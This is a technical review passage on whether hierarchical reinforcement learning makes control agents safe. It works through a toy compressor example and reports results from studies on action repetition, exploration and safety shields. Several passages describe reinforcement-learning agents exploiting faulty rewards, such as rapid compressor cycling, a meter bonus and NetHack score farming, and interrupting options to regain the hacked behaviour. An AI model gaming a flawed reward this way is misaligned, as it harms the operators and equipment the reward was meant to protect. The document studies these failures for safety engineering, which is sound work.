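The restriction does not require a hierarchy. Metelli and colleagues prove that repeating every action for k steps is equivalent to following a flat policy in a modified decision process, where each step lasts k times as long and its reward is the discounted sum of the rewards from the k original steps. A flat agent that can change the compressor only every two hours has the same guarantee as a hierarchical agent with two-hour options.

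Metelli and colleagues also show that, under this restriction, the best attainable return can only fall as k grows. How far it falls depends on how fast the state changes. The loss is small if the state changes slowly and a good policy acts similarly in similar states, because an action that was right a moment ago is still nearly right. If the state changes quickly, the loss can be severe even at k = 2.

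Their experiments, which trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data, show both the cost of repeating actions and a benefit. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the average return rose from 169.9 with no repetition to 239.5 at k = 4, then collapsed to 10.0 at k = 8 because the pole falls over during a hold of eight short steps. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the return improved from −111.1 to −92.4 at k = 32. Repetition cannot raise the best attainable return, so both improvements came from easier learning. A hold as long as two hours may suit a slower system, such as a well-insulated cold store.

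Restricting the policies also affects whether two rewards conflict. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a written reward and a true reward hackable if the set of policies being compared contains a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. In the compressor table, five-minute switching scores higher than two-hour holds on the written reward, but the owner prefers two-hour holds. Among schedules of two, four and eight hours, the written reward gives the same ranking as the owner's preferences.

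Skalse and colleagues prove that such agreement is impossible over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same value. For a finite set of policies, there is always a reward that avoids the conflict and is neither equivalent to the original nor trivial, provided the set meets a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that the reward an engineer wrote is one of these.

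The impossibility proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Return is also a weighted sum of how often a high-level policy chooses each option, so the conclusion very likely carries over to agents that choose among options at random. For example, a compressor agent that picks a two-hour hold nine times in ten, and an eight-hour hold otherwise, earns 7.69 on the written reward, while steady four-hour holds earn 7.60. After accounting for wear, the mixed policy is worth 6.73 and the steady one 6.98. The minimum hold leaves this conflict in place but reduces the owner's loss from 27.60 points per step to 0.25.

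### Making the behaviour hard to find

The chiller hierarchy probably had a soft bias instead, meaning the unsafe policy was available but the agent was unlikely to find it.

How long such a bias lasts depends on how the exploit produces reward. In the toy compressor, an agent that holds for two hours averages 8.80 points per step. The first time it tries a five-minute hold, it gets 9.95. One trial is enough to show that short holds earn more reward, so ordinary learning will soon shorten the agent's holds.

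A different flaw could stay hidden for much longer. If a faulty meter gives the agent a large bonus whenever the compressor switches at ten steps in a row, a flat agent that flips a coin for the setting at each step earns the bonus once in 1,024 tries. A second agent also flips a coin for the setting, but draws the length of each hold at random from the eight that Matthews and colleagues allow (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps). It has to switch ten times and draw the shortest length nine times, which happens about once in 137 billion tries.

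The unsafe policy still scores highest, so the protection depends on the agent continuing to choose holds as it does now. If some other part of the reward leads the agent to pick the shortest hold half the time, the chance rises to one in 524,288. A plant that makes a decision every five minutes might take years to make that many tries, but a fast simulator could make them in an afternoon.

Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about which policies an agent will find, because improvements in training often produce sudden changes in behaviour. They cite a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. In other experiments they describe, the written and true rewards rose together until the true reward abruptly collapsed, so an engineer who stopped testing before the collapse would see only improvement.

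Hierarchy can also make an exploit easier to find. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) removed any advantages hierarchy has for exploration and generalisation. The hierarchical agents still learned faster, because information about a reward travelled back over many steps at once. Once an agent had received a faulty bonus, information about that bonus would presumably travel back just as fast.

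Matthews and colleagues trained a hierarchical agent on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and concluded that the hierarchy's advantage came from wider exploration. An agent can raise NetHack's own score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. They therefore trained on a reward for uncovering new parts of the map, rather than relying on the hierarchy to correct a bad reward.

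### Dividing the reward

When the two levels learn from different rewards, they can settle on a pair of policies that neither can improve alone, even if another pair would earn more in total. Suppose the high-level agent chooses between long and short holds, and the low-level agent chooses whether to run the compressor gently or hard. The written reward is the sum of their shares.

| Joint behaviour | High-level share | Low-level share | Written reward |
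|---|---|---|---|
| Long holds, gentle running | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Long holds, hard running | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Short holds, gentle running | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Short holds, hard running | 2 | 8 | 10 |

A single learner that receives the whole reward will choose short holds and hard running, which earn 10 points. When the reward is divided between two agents, the high-level agent prefers long holds whatever the low-level agent does, because they earn it 4 points instead of 3, or 3 instead of 2. The low-level agent prefers gentle running when holds are long, so the two settle on long holds and gentle running. This earns 8 points in total, and the compressor lasts longer.

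If "long" and "short" are swapped in the table, long holds give the best total, but the same division of the reward leads the agents to short ones. Splitting an objective makes control safe only if someone designs the high-level agent's share to favour the safe choice. Wong and colleagues' high-level agent kept the whole balance bonus, so its share still favoured cycling.

A related gap appears even when both levels learn from the task reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, by Thomas Dietterich, introduces the term "recursively optimal" for a hierarchy in which each policy is the best one given the policies below it. The low-level policies can then learn their subtasks without knowing why the high-level policy called them. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* proves that Dietterich's algorithm converges to such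 a solution, which may not be the best overall. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a subtask's value in this method counts rewards only until the subtask ends. A low-level policy with two hours to run might therefore save electricity by letting the store warm up to its limit, leaving the next policy to start from there. The hierarchy then loses return without avoiding an exploit, and in this case the system is also less safe.

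### What the learning-speed theorems assume

Fruit and Lazaric compare the regret bound for learning with options to the bound for a similar flat algorithm. They assume that the options preserve the optimal policy, that there are no more options than basic actions, and that no option exceeds a fixed length. If moving between distant states takes about as long with options as without them, and the longest option is short by comparison, the ratio of the options bound to the flat bound is roughly √(decisions/steps). For 24-step options, this ratio is √(1/24), or about a fifth.

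Fruit and Lazaric's grid example shows how much the design of an option matters. An agent moves through a square grid towards a target, and each option moves it up to m cells in one direction, stopping at a random point along the way. With a suitable m, the agent learns faster than with single steps. If each option instead always moves the agent exactly m cells, the agent can still reach the target along a shortest path, but it may struggle to reach a neighbouring cell, and no value of m meets their condition for faster learning.

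This creates a tension between learning quickly and staying safe, because the options that helped learning were ones that might end after a single step, which a minimum dwell time rules out. Holds that end at random do not remove the tension, since some are very short. They also have no maximum length, so Fruit and Lazaric's bound for them eventually becomes worse than the bound for flat learning. Fruit and Lazaric do not know whether this reflects a real weakness of such holds or only their method of proof.

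Fruit and Lazaric assume the options are given, but in practice the low-level policies often have to be learned at the same time as the high-level one. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) analyse that case in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*. They study how many episodes an algorithm needs before it can stop and return a policy that is, with high probability, within ε of the best hierarchical one.

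Suppose a building has M rooms, each with S positions, and the agent has A actions. An episode consists of K subtasks of H steps each. If the agent can earn at most one point in total per episode, for example by reaching a goal, the bounds are (leaving out logarithmic factors)

flat: MSAK²H²/ε²  hierarchical: SAK²H²/ε².

The number of rooms doesn't appear in the hierarchical bound, because all the rooms work the same way and what the agent learns in one applies in the others. With 100 rooms, the hierarchical bound is 100 times smaller than the flat one. With rewards at every step, the hierarchy has the lower bound only if H², the square of the subtask length, is less than the number of rooms, M, so subtasks of 24 steps would need more than 576 rooms. In the paper's experiments with small rooms and a single goal, the flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms, while the hierarchical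 one handled 324.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The algorithm must be given the division into rooms and subtasks in advance, along with a reward for each subtask. A low-level policy that is nearly optimal for its subtask must also end up in nearly the same places, and collect nearly the same task reward, as an optimal one. This second assumption fails if a subtask has two exits with subtask rewards of 1 and 0.99, because a policy that takes the wrong exit scores almost perfectly but leaves the agent in a different room. It also fails if two policies are equally good for the subtask but collect different amounts of task reward. Similarly, two low-level policies could score equally well even though one of them damages the machine.

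Jonsson and colleagues say that in every example they know of that meets these conditions, each subtask always ends in one particular state. The chiller hierarchy's subtasks instead ended when their time was up, whatever temperature the plant had reached.

Theorists usually assume good options instead of deriving them because whether an option is good depends on the solution to the task, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Klissarov and colleagues note that discovering options takes computation and may take extra experience, so the hierarchy is worthwhile only if the agent uses the options long enough to save more than their discovery required.

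These theorems bound the time an agent needs to come close to the best policy under the reward it receives. None of them concerns safety. If the options allow cycling and the reward favours it, an agent with a better bound may learn to cycle sooner.

### When a commitment becomes dangerous

Suppose a sensor can detect falling oil pressure at any moment, and the compressor must then stop within ten minutes or be destroyed. An agent that has committed to a two-hour run to protect the compressor from wear can't decide to stop it until the run ends. If the alarm is equally likely at any time during the run, the average delay is an hour, and the agent stops the compressor in time only when the alarm comes in the last ten minutes, which is about 8% of cases.

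Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a problem in which an agent must switch something off soon after an alert and must never do so without one. An agent that fixes the length of each action beforehand can react in time only if its actions are very short. For such an agent, the number of decisions and the noise in the learning signal grow without limit as the permitted reaction time shrinks towards zero.

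In their method, the policy chooses an action and a region of states around the current one, and the agent repeats the action until the state leaves that region. In tests on eight simulated control tasks, this method beat fixed durations on most of the tasks where random forces or noise disturbed the agent. A pendulum controller learned to use large regions when the pendulum was moving slowly and small ones when it was moving fast.

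Sutton and colleagues had proved a more general result about interruption. At every step, the agent stops its current option if choosing again has a higher value than continuing. The resulting policy is at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better wherever an interruption might occur. In their navigation example, an agent that walked all the way to each landmark needed 600 steps to reach its goal. With interruption it cut the corners and needed 474, compared with 425 for the best policy in basic actions. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended interruption to problems where the aim is the highest average reward per step, as in the toy compressor.

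But the values in this comparison come from the written reward. An agent confined to two-hour holds averages 8.80 points per step. Five minutes into a hold, the remaining 23 steps would average 8.75 points each, while a new hold would average 8.80, so the agent interrupts. It interrupts again five minutes later, and the compressor returns to rapid cycling. Interruption thus recovers the 1.15 points per step lost to the restriction. Park and colleagues' regions could shrink in the same way, since the agent learns their size from the reward, and "safe" in the method's name refers to reacting in time.

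A designer can avoid this by letting a hold end early only for a named emergency, such as the oil-pressure alarm. If the alarm sounds once a month, the compressor has one short run a month. But the emergency must be something the agent cannot easily cause. If a hold may also end whenever the store comes within a tenth of a degree of its limit, the agent can keep the store near the limit and switch at any time.

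The designer can also keep the commitment and leave a margin, as Alshiekh and colleagues did when they closed the valve of their water tank well before the tank was full. A margin works for a water level because the level rises at a known maximum rate, but it does not work for a sudden loss of oil pressure.

### The argument for safety under a faulty reward

As an argument for using hierarchy as a safety method, the strongest form of the claim needs five premises:

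1. Every optimal policy for the written reward is unsafe.
2. The hierarchical agent's training ends at a policy that avoids the unsafe behaviour.
3. That policy creates no other hazard.
4. It would stay safe under longer training, a better algorithm or changed conditions.
5. The hierarchy itself is responsible, so a flat agent given the same restrictions and rewards would not be as safe.

If premise 1 is false, the reward has a safe optimum, and a flat agent might need only better training. The claim about learning, that the hierarchy learns faster, may still hold.

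For the chillers, the calculations in the previous section support premise 1, and the tests support premises 2 and 3 in one simulated plant. Premise 4 is doubtful if a soft bias alone kept the hierarchy from cycling. The study had no flat agent with a minimum dwell time, so it did not test premise 5.

Letting the agent interrupt its options whenever it expects to earn more of the written reward by doing so undermines premise 2, because the agent can return to the behaviour the options were meant to prevent. If the reward is divided between levels, whether premise 2 holds depends on what each level receives. Even when the division works, it works because of how the rewards were chosen, so it is hard to say that the reward went unchanged.

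A hard restriction satisfies premises 2 and 4 for the hazard it covers. Premise 3 then depends on whether anything dangerous can happen during a hold. Premise 5 fails, because a flat agent that may act only every two hours is just as safe. The designer has to know that the compressor needs two hours, and can give that number to either a hierarchical or a flat agent.

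## Experiments that isolate what hierarchy contributes

A flat agent that observes the full state can in theory do as well as any hierarchical agent, but hierarchical agents have solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Klissarov and colleagues name three advantages that could explain this: hierarchical agents explore more usefully, learn more easily which decisions earned a reward, and carry skills over to new tasks. To find out which of these matters, researchers build agents that have one advantage without the others. These experiments test the weakest form of the claim, that a hierarchical agent can learn a task where a flat agent with the same reward fails.

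### Options in the four-room grid

An early test of this kind used the same grid of four rooms as Sutton and colleagues. Researchers had earlier written programs that discovered useful subgoals, such as doorways, and turned them into options partway through training. Agents with these options learned faster than those without them. But the programs also used experience replay, in which an agent stores its experiences and learns from the same ones several times.

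*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) separated the effect of options from the effect of replaying experience. After 20 episodes, one agent replayed its stored experience to create options for walking to the doorways. Another made the same number of updates by replaying its experience four times, without creating any options. Both agents improved by the same amount.

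An agent that had the doorway options from the start learned more slowly than an agent with no options. It explored partly at random, and whenever it picked an option, it walked to a doorway at least five steps from the goal, undoing any progress it had just made. The options helped only if the agent could not use them in the room with the goal, or if it received them after 20 episodes of ordinary learning.

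Jong and colleagues then made the agents explore more thoroughly. Each agent started with a high estimate of every action's value and kept trying actions until experience brought the estimates down. Agents with and without options now learned equally fast, even when one of the options led straight to the goal, because an agent still had to try all the basic actions to learn that none was better. Jong and colleagues argue that options can help an agent that explores thoroughly only if they replace the basic actions in part of the grid, which leaves less to try.

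### Four tasks for a simulated ant

By 2019, the most impressive results for hierarchy came from simulated robots, which are much more complex than a grid with 104 cells. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which the agent moves by applying torques at its joints. The ant has to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or do the same in a maze. After 10 million steps of training, hierarchical agents performed well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents had made almost no progress.

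The best hierarchical method was HIRO. Every ten steps, its high-level policy picks a position relative to the ant, and its low-level policy earns an intrinsic reward for getting close to that position. The high-level policy learns from the task reward. Nachum and colleagues considered four reasons why this might work and reached the following verdicts:

| Possible benefit | Does it matter? |
|---|---|
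| The high-level policy trains on ten-step stretches, so news of a reward travels back faster | Yes, but only because it adds up rewards over several steps |
| The agent explores by keeping to one goal for several steps, so it gets further | Yes, and it helps flat agents too |
| Positions are easier to learn about than joint torques | No |
| Trying out random positions is more useful than trying out random torques | Yes, and it helps flat agents too |

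HIRO's ten-step interval sets two things, which the team varied separately. The first is the number of steps over which the high-level policy adds up rewards in training. Any number above one worked about equally well, but a single step did badly on the corridor and obstacle tasks. The second is how long the agent keeps a goal while it gathers experience. Keeping goals longer tended to help on three of the four tasks, but an agent that picked a new goal at every step often still made more progress than the flat agents. Keeping a goal for several steps, which is the part that would protect a compressor, therefore explained only some of the advantage.

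Next, the team trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchy. It took 30% of its training data from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchy, with a slight drop on the corridor task. It should have done clearly worse if the hierarchy succeeded because positions are easier to learn about than torques. The shadow agent needed multi-step returns to match the hierarchy, adding up three actual rewards before relying on its own estimate of the rest. But a flat agent with multi-step returns and without the hierarchy's experience made almost no progress. The hierarchy's main contribution was therefore the experience it gathered.

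The shadow agent cannot replace a hierarchy, since it needs one to supply its data. Nachum and colleagues therefore built two flat methods that explore in a similar way on their own:

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one flat policy on the task and another to reach random positions. While gathering experience, the agent chooses between them at regular intervals and picks the position-seeking policy one time in five.
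- **Switching Ensemble** trains five flat policies on the task and picks one of them at random at each interval.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the block maze, and Switching Ensemble on the obstacle task. Explore & Exploit also needs a reward for reaching positions, just as HIRO's low-level policy does, so it saves little design work. Switching Ensemble is the stronger evidence that the hierarchy was unnecessary, because it used only the task reward.

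Like the hierarchy, both flat methods also keep several policies in separate neural networks. When the team merged the networks, the hierarchy and the flat methods all performed worse. Part of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from using separate networks.

Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried. They did not test hierarchies that choose their own intervals, as the chiller hierarchy did, and they did not measure transfer to new tasks. They also note that tasks with sparser rewards might benefit from other ways of exploring.

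### Hierarchy with and without extra rewards

HIRO's low-level policy had an intrinsic reward, while the ordinary flat agents had no equivalent. A hierarchy can therefore win such a comparison because of its structure or because of the extra reward. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations with two flat agents and two hierarchical ones. One agent of each kind learned from the task reward alone, and the other also received a set of option rewards. The flat agent with option rewards received them as a weighted sum, with weights from a grid search, while its hierarchical counterpart used a separate option for each reward.

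One test was a G-shaped maze in which the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall, so it must first move away. The option rewards were for speed in each of four directions. The hierarchy with option rewards reached the goal in about 70% of attempts, and the other three agents never did. In a small game of collecting gold before leaving by a staircase, the same hierarchy scored close to the optimum of 28 points, while the others stalled between 20 and 23 and did not improve with further training. On NetHack, after 30 billion steps, the hierarchy with only the task reward did about as well as the two flat agents, and the hierarchy with option rewards did better than all three.

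In these tests, neither the structure nor the extra rewards helped on their own. This complicates the idea that hierarchy works under an unchanged reward, because the successful agent had several additional ones. However, Henaff and colleagues also tried a variant on two small games where an algorithm, rather than a person, generated most of the option rewards by encouraging the options to visit different places. That agent learned more slowly but finished about as well.

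A fixed weighted sum is also a poor way to use option rewards. In NetHack, a constant bonus for health discourages the agent from fighting, whereas a hierarchical agent can seek health when it is hurt and score when it is well. In the maze, if the rewards for opposite directions are exact opposites, any fixed weighting always favors the same direction, but the route around a G has to turn several times. Henaff and colleagues did not test flat agents that switch between the rewards, as Nachum and colleagues' flat explorers would have. Their result shows that a flat agent with fixed weights fails, but it does not show whether one with better exploration would.

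They also found that flat agents could solve all the standard versions of these mazes, given enough training. Some of hierarchy's reputation may therefore come from comparisons that stopped training too early. Matthews and colleagues extended the method and credited exploration, partly because the high-level policy's time horizon made little difference.

### Learning from recorded data

Exploration cannot explain every advantage of hierarchy, because hierarchical methods have also done well in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything itself. Zhou and Kao (2025) investigated why in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*. On a large ant maze, a leading hierarchical method called HIQL reached the goal in 90% of tests, compared with 16% for a flat method that estimated values in the same way.

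Part of the difference comes from discounting. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and γ is 0.99. From 500 steps away, one step of progress raises the discounted value by about 0.00007, which small errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide. From 25 steps away, one step raises it by about 0.008, more than 100 times as much. Good actions are therefore much easier to distinguish from bad ones when a low-level policy aims for a nearby subgoal.

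Zhou and Kao built a flat agent that used subgoals only to judge its actions, and it succeeded in 55% of tests. They attributed the rest of the gap to the recordings. The robot's action at a given moment was usually a reasonable way to get to where it was a little later, but much less often a good way to reach a distant goal. A policy that trains only on nearby goals therefore has many more good examples to learn from.

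Their final method, SAW, first trains a short-range policy on nearby goals. It then trains a flat policy for distant goals to imitate the actions the short-range policy would take toward subgoals in the recordings. Subgoals that bring the agent closer to its destination get more weight. After training, the flat policy alone chooses every action.

In giant mazes, SAW succeeded in 73% of tests with a simulated ant, against 65% for HIQL, and in 35% with a simulated humanoid, against 12%. Across 20 datasets, it was never more than three percentage points behind HIQL. The comparison is slightly uneven because HIQL's scores come from an earlier benchmark paper and Zhou and Kao adjusted SAW's training for one of the tasks. SAW's results show that the finished controller can be flat, which matters to an engineer who wants a simple one. But training still relies on subgoals and a second policy, and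 somebody has to set up the two time scales.

The best case for keeping the hierarchy comes from harder tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on up to a billion recorded steps of four robot tasks, including one with eight cubes to move. Standard flat methods stalled far below full success, and making one method's networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this.

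The team distinguishes two difficulties with long tasks. First, a learner that looks one step ahead bases each value estimate on the next one, so errors build up. In a simulated combination lock, where a single wrong choice sends the agent back to the start, an agent with one-step updates deteriorated faster as the lock grew longer than one that added up rewards over 64 steps. A flat agent can also add up rewards over many steps, so this remedy doesn't require a hierarchy. Second, the right action for a distant goal depends on everything in between, which makes the policy itself hard to learn. A hierarchy makes this easier by letting one policy choose a subgoal and another choose the actions to reach it.

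The two remedies helped on different tasks. With eight cubes, agents without a hierarchical policy struggled to succeed at all. Only a method that combined both remedies made real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master them all. The comparison did not include SAW. On Zhou and Kao's hardest cube task, which had three cubes, SAW succeeded in 4% of tests and HIQL in 3%, so it is unclear whether a flattened hierarchy could handle eight.

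A hierarchy usually has more parameters than a flat agent, but this doesn't seem to explain its advantage. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares agents that plan using a learned model of the world. In an object-pushing task with distant goals, a flat planner succeeded in 17% of tests with 44 million parameters and 15% with 98 million, while a hierarchical planner with 94 million succeeded in 61%. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can discard information the agent needs to identify the best policy.

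### Which level does the work

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared the contributions of the two levels. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent trains on recordings without knowing the task, then receives a reward function and must act on it without further training. The researchers trained the high-level policy last and kept everything else fixed, so they could test the same agent without it.

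| Success rate | Medium maze | Large maze | Maze with teleports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, both levels | 93% | 73% | 42% |
| HIQL, low level only | 73% | 23% | 32% |
| New method, both levels | 87% | 66% | 40% |
| New method, low level only | 70% | 37% | 29% |
| Older method (FB), both levels | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Older method (FB), low level only | 47% | 21% | 25% |

The high-level policy clearly helped HIQL and the new method, but it did little for the older method and may have hurt it in the maze with teleports. To find out why, Stojanovic and Proutiere paired the older method's high-level policy with the new method's low-level policy. Success rose by 30%, 90% and 74% compared with the original older method. They concluded that the older method had chosen useful subgoals but its low-level policy was too weak to reach them.

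The improvement comes from the low-level policy, but there is little evidence that the subgoals were useful. The relative gains imply success rates of about 65%, 38% and 23% for the mixed agent. The new low-level policy had achieved 70%, 37% and 29% without a high-level policy, so the older method's subgoals seem to have added nothing. A high-level policy can contribute a great deal, as it did for HIQL, but a weak result from a hierarchy is hard to interpret until someone has tested its two levels separately.

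These mazes reward the agent only for reaching a goal. When Stojanovic and Proutiere instead spread rewards over several regions of a giant maze, their agent also did well without its high-level policy, probably because nearby rewards were enough to guide it. An agent controlling a chiller or compressor receives a reward at every step, so it may gain less from a hierarchy than the maze results suggest.

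### What a better explorer finds

None of these comparisons measured safety outcomes such as collisions, wear or broken limits, only success rates, game scores and the number of steps to a goal. Even the scores can mislead, since Henaff and colleagues trained their NetHack agents on the game's score, which is exploitable. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does count violations and reports more of them for a flat version of its agent, but attributes this to that version's inability to look more than ten steps ahead.

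If exploration is the main benefit of hierarchy, a flat agent can have it too. A flat agent controlling a compressor could hold each exploratory setting for two hours during training instead of drawing a new one every five minutes. If the reward sensibly penalised each switch, the agent would soon experience schedules with few switches and learn to prefer them. But the trained agent could still switch every five minutes, and it would learn to do so if the reward favoured rapid switching.

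Better exploration can also uncover exploits that weaker exploration would miss. Suppose a faulty meter stops counting electricity once the compressor has run continuously for three hours. An agent that flips a coin every five minutes has about one chance in 69 billion of choosing "on" for three hours in a row. If it instead flips a coin for each two-hour hold, it has one chance in four of choosing "on" twice in a row, which keeps the compressor running for four hours. It may then learn to run the compressor all day and freeze the food.

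The hierarchy was probably gentle on the chillers because it rarely tried rapid cycling. Jong and colleagues' results suggest that this protection depends on how the agent explores, since their options made no difference once the agents explored thoroughly. Reversing the roles in the shadow experiment could test this on the chillers. Wong and colleagues could have trained the hierarchy partly on the flat agent's experience of rapid cycling, without changing the hierarchy's design or reward. If it then began to cycle the chillers rapidly, it would have avoided doing so earlier because it hadn't learned how much reward rapid cycling brings.

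## Benchmarks that count safety violations

Safety benchmarks measure each agent's reward for the task, such as reaching a goal, and separately count its collisions, broken rules or steps in a danger zone. This allows a direct test of the strongest form of the claim, that dividing control between two levels is enough to make an agent safe. If that were true, a hierarchical agent trained only on the task reward should have few safety violations.

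### Hierarchies without a safety signal

Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, tested hierarchical agents on a version of the four-room grid with pits on the short route to the goal. Reaching the goal earned 1,000 points, and the reward had no term for pits. Instead, each step into a pit added 10 to a separate cost, which had a limit of 30 per episode. An agent trained only on the reward learned to reach the goal but exceeded the limit. A second agent, which also had to respect the limit, took a longer route, stayed within the limit and earned the same reward.

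Committing to each subgoal for longer reduces switching, but it does not keep an agent out of a pit. If a subgoal lies on the far side of the pit, the agent has no incentive to go around it.

The result is similar when the agent learns its own options. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) adds a slippery patch to the four rooms. Each step on the patch gives a random reward between −15 and 15. These rewards average zero, the same as ordinary floor, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the patch. The agent with plain learned options took the shortest route, which went through the patch. When the researchers added a penalty for unpredictable outcomes, the agent went round it.

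That penalty equates safety with predictability, so it would not protect a chiller from switching every five minutes, which is quite predictable. The penalty's weight also needs careful tuning. In the video game Q\*bert, a weight of 0.05 raised the average score from 16,881 to 17,642, while a weight of 0.15 cut it to 1,478.

A hierarchy without a safety signal can stay under a safety limit on average and still exceed it in many runs. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested an earlier method, SORB, in which a planner picks waypoints and a learned policy travels between them. Each step in a hazard added a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the limit was 10 per run. SORB's average cost was 8.06, but 30.5% of its runs went over the limit. Lu and colleagues' own hierarchy accounts for the limit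 when it plans. At its most lenient setting, its average cost was similar, at 7.90, but only 16% of runs went over the limit. At its strictest setting, 7% did.

In a first-person maze with a narrow safe passage, SORB did worse, with a cost above 8 in more than half of its runs. When Lu and colleagues gave their own method a cost limit of 8, it exceeded the limit in 5% of runs.

These results are strong evidence that hierarchy does not make an agent safe against every hazard. They do not show whether it can make chiller control safe, because none of these benchmarks counts switches or wear.

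### Judging a whole option in advance

Ascari and colleagues compared options alone with several ways of adding safety to them. Their agent drives across LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and earns 1 point for arriving. In about half the episodes, school is in session and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map is smaller and has no military zone, but 30% of the time the agent repeats its last move instead of making the one it chose. If it brakes only when it is next to a pedestrian, it may not stop in time.

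Any violation ends the episode before the agent can earn the point. This reward therefore already favours safe routes, unlike the reward on the grid with pits. The comparison is mainly about how many violations each agent causes while it learns.

The agent has four options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one compass direction. Hand-written rules give p(s, a), the probability that a single action a is safe in state s. The probability that a whole option o is safe is the expected product of these values over the T steps it lasts:

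P(safe | s, o) = E[p(s₀, a₀) × p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)].

The expectation E averages over the ways the option might unfold. Small risks add up quickly in this product. If an option lasts 20 steps and each step is safe with probability 0.99, the whole option is safe with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. A shield that checks only the next action would calculate 0.99 at every step, which understates the risk of the whole option.

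To compute the product directly, the agent would need a model of how the city behaves. Ascari and colleagues avoid this by writing it in a recursive form:

P(safe | s, o) = E[p(s, a) × (β(s') + (1 − β(s')) × P(safe | s', o))].

β(s') is the probability that the option ends on reaching the next state s'. If it ends there, only the safety of the current step counts. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the current step's safety by the safety of the rest of the option. In the 20-step example, the value is 0.99 with one step left, 0.98 with two, and 0.82 with all 20. A neural network called a safety critic learns these values from experience. After each step, it adjusts its estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation.

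The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the agent would choose each of two options half the time, and their estimated safety is 0.82 and 0.10. After shielding, it chooses them 89% and 11% of the time. If the estimates are 0.10 and 0.05, it chooses them 67% and 33% of the time, so the shield does not stop the agent from starting an option when every option is dangerous.

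On the large map, the agents trained for 500,000 steps, with these results:

| Agent | Learned to reach the goal? | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no safety method | No | Few |
| Flat, shield on single actions | No | Few |
| Options with a penalty in the reward | No | Few |
| Options alone | Yes | Most |
| Options with a Lagrangian penalty | Yes | About a quarter fewer than options alone |
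| Options with a shield learned during training | Yes | 87% fewer than options alone |
| Options with a pretrained shield | Yes | Almost none |

The Lagrangian agent adjusts its penalty weight to meet a cost limit. The shield learned during training had 83% fewer violations than this agent, and the "about a quarter" in the table follows from that figure. The Lagrangian agent caused about 770 violations in the researchers' tuning runs, so the totals were probably around 1,000 for options alone and 130 for the shield.

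Only the agents with options reached the goal, but they also caused the most violations. The flat agents caused fewer, partly because they never learned to cross the city.

The penalty results are useful because Wong and colleagues said so little about the penalties they tried on the chillers. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties, from 0.1 to 1 point per violation, and on the large map the agent's return was zero with all of them. Presumably the agent was penalized many times before it ever reached the goal, and learned to stay on streets where it had not been penalized. This supports the complaint that penalties are hard to use, but the agent was hierarchical, so having options did not make the penalty any easier to tune.

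The Lagrangian agent did not achieve both safety and success. Of 16 settings on the large map, those that earned close to the full return caused between 773 and 864 violations, while those with fewer than 300 violations never reached the goal.

On the stochastic map, every agent learned a nearly optimal route. Compared with putting a penalty in the reward, the pretrained shield reduced violations by 99%, and the shield learned during training reduced them by 79%. The pretrained figures probably overstate the benefit, because the critic has to learn which streets are dangerous and the count appears to leave out violations during pretraining. Those violations would matter if the critic were pretrained in a real city rather than a simulator.

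Both option shields were also safer than the shield on single actions, by 98% and 75%. The advantage may come from looking further ahead, which a flat agent can do too. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained a flat agent alongside a cautious backup policy. Before each action, a shield estimates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state if the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action. Their agents had fewer violations than agents trained with similar methods and still earned good returns. The method can also keep track of past events, so it could enforce a rule such as "never switch twice within two hours".

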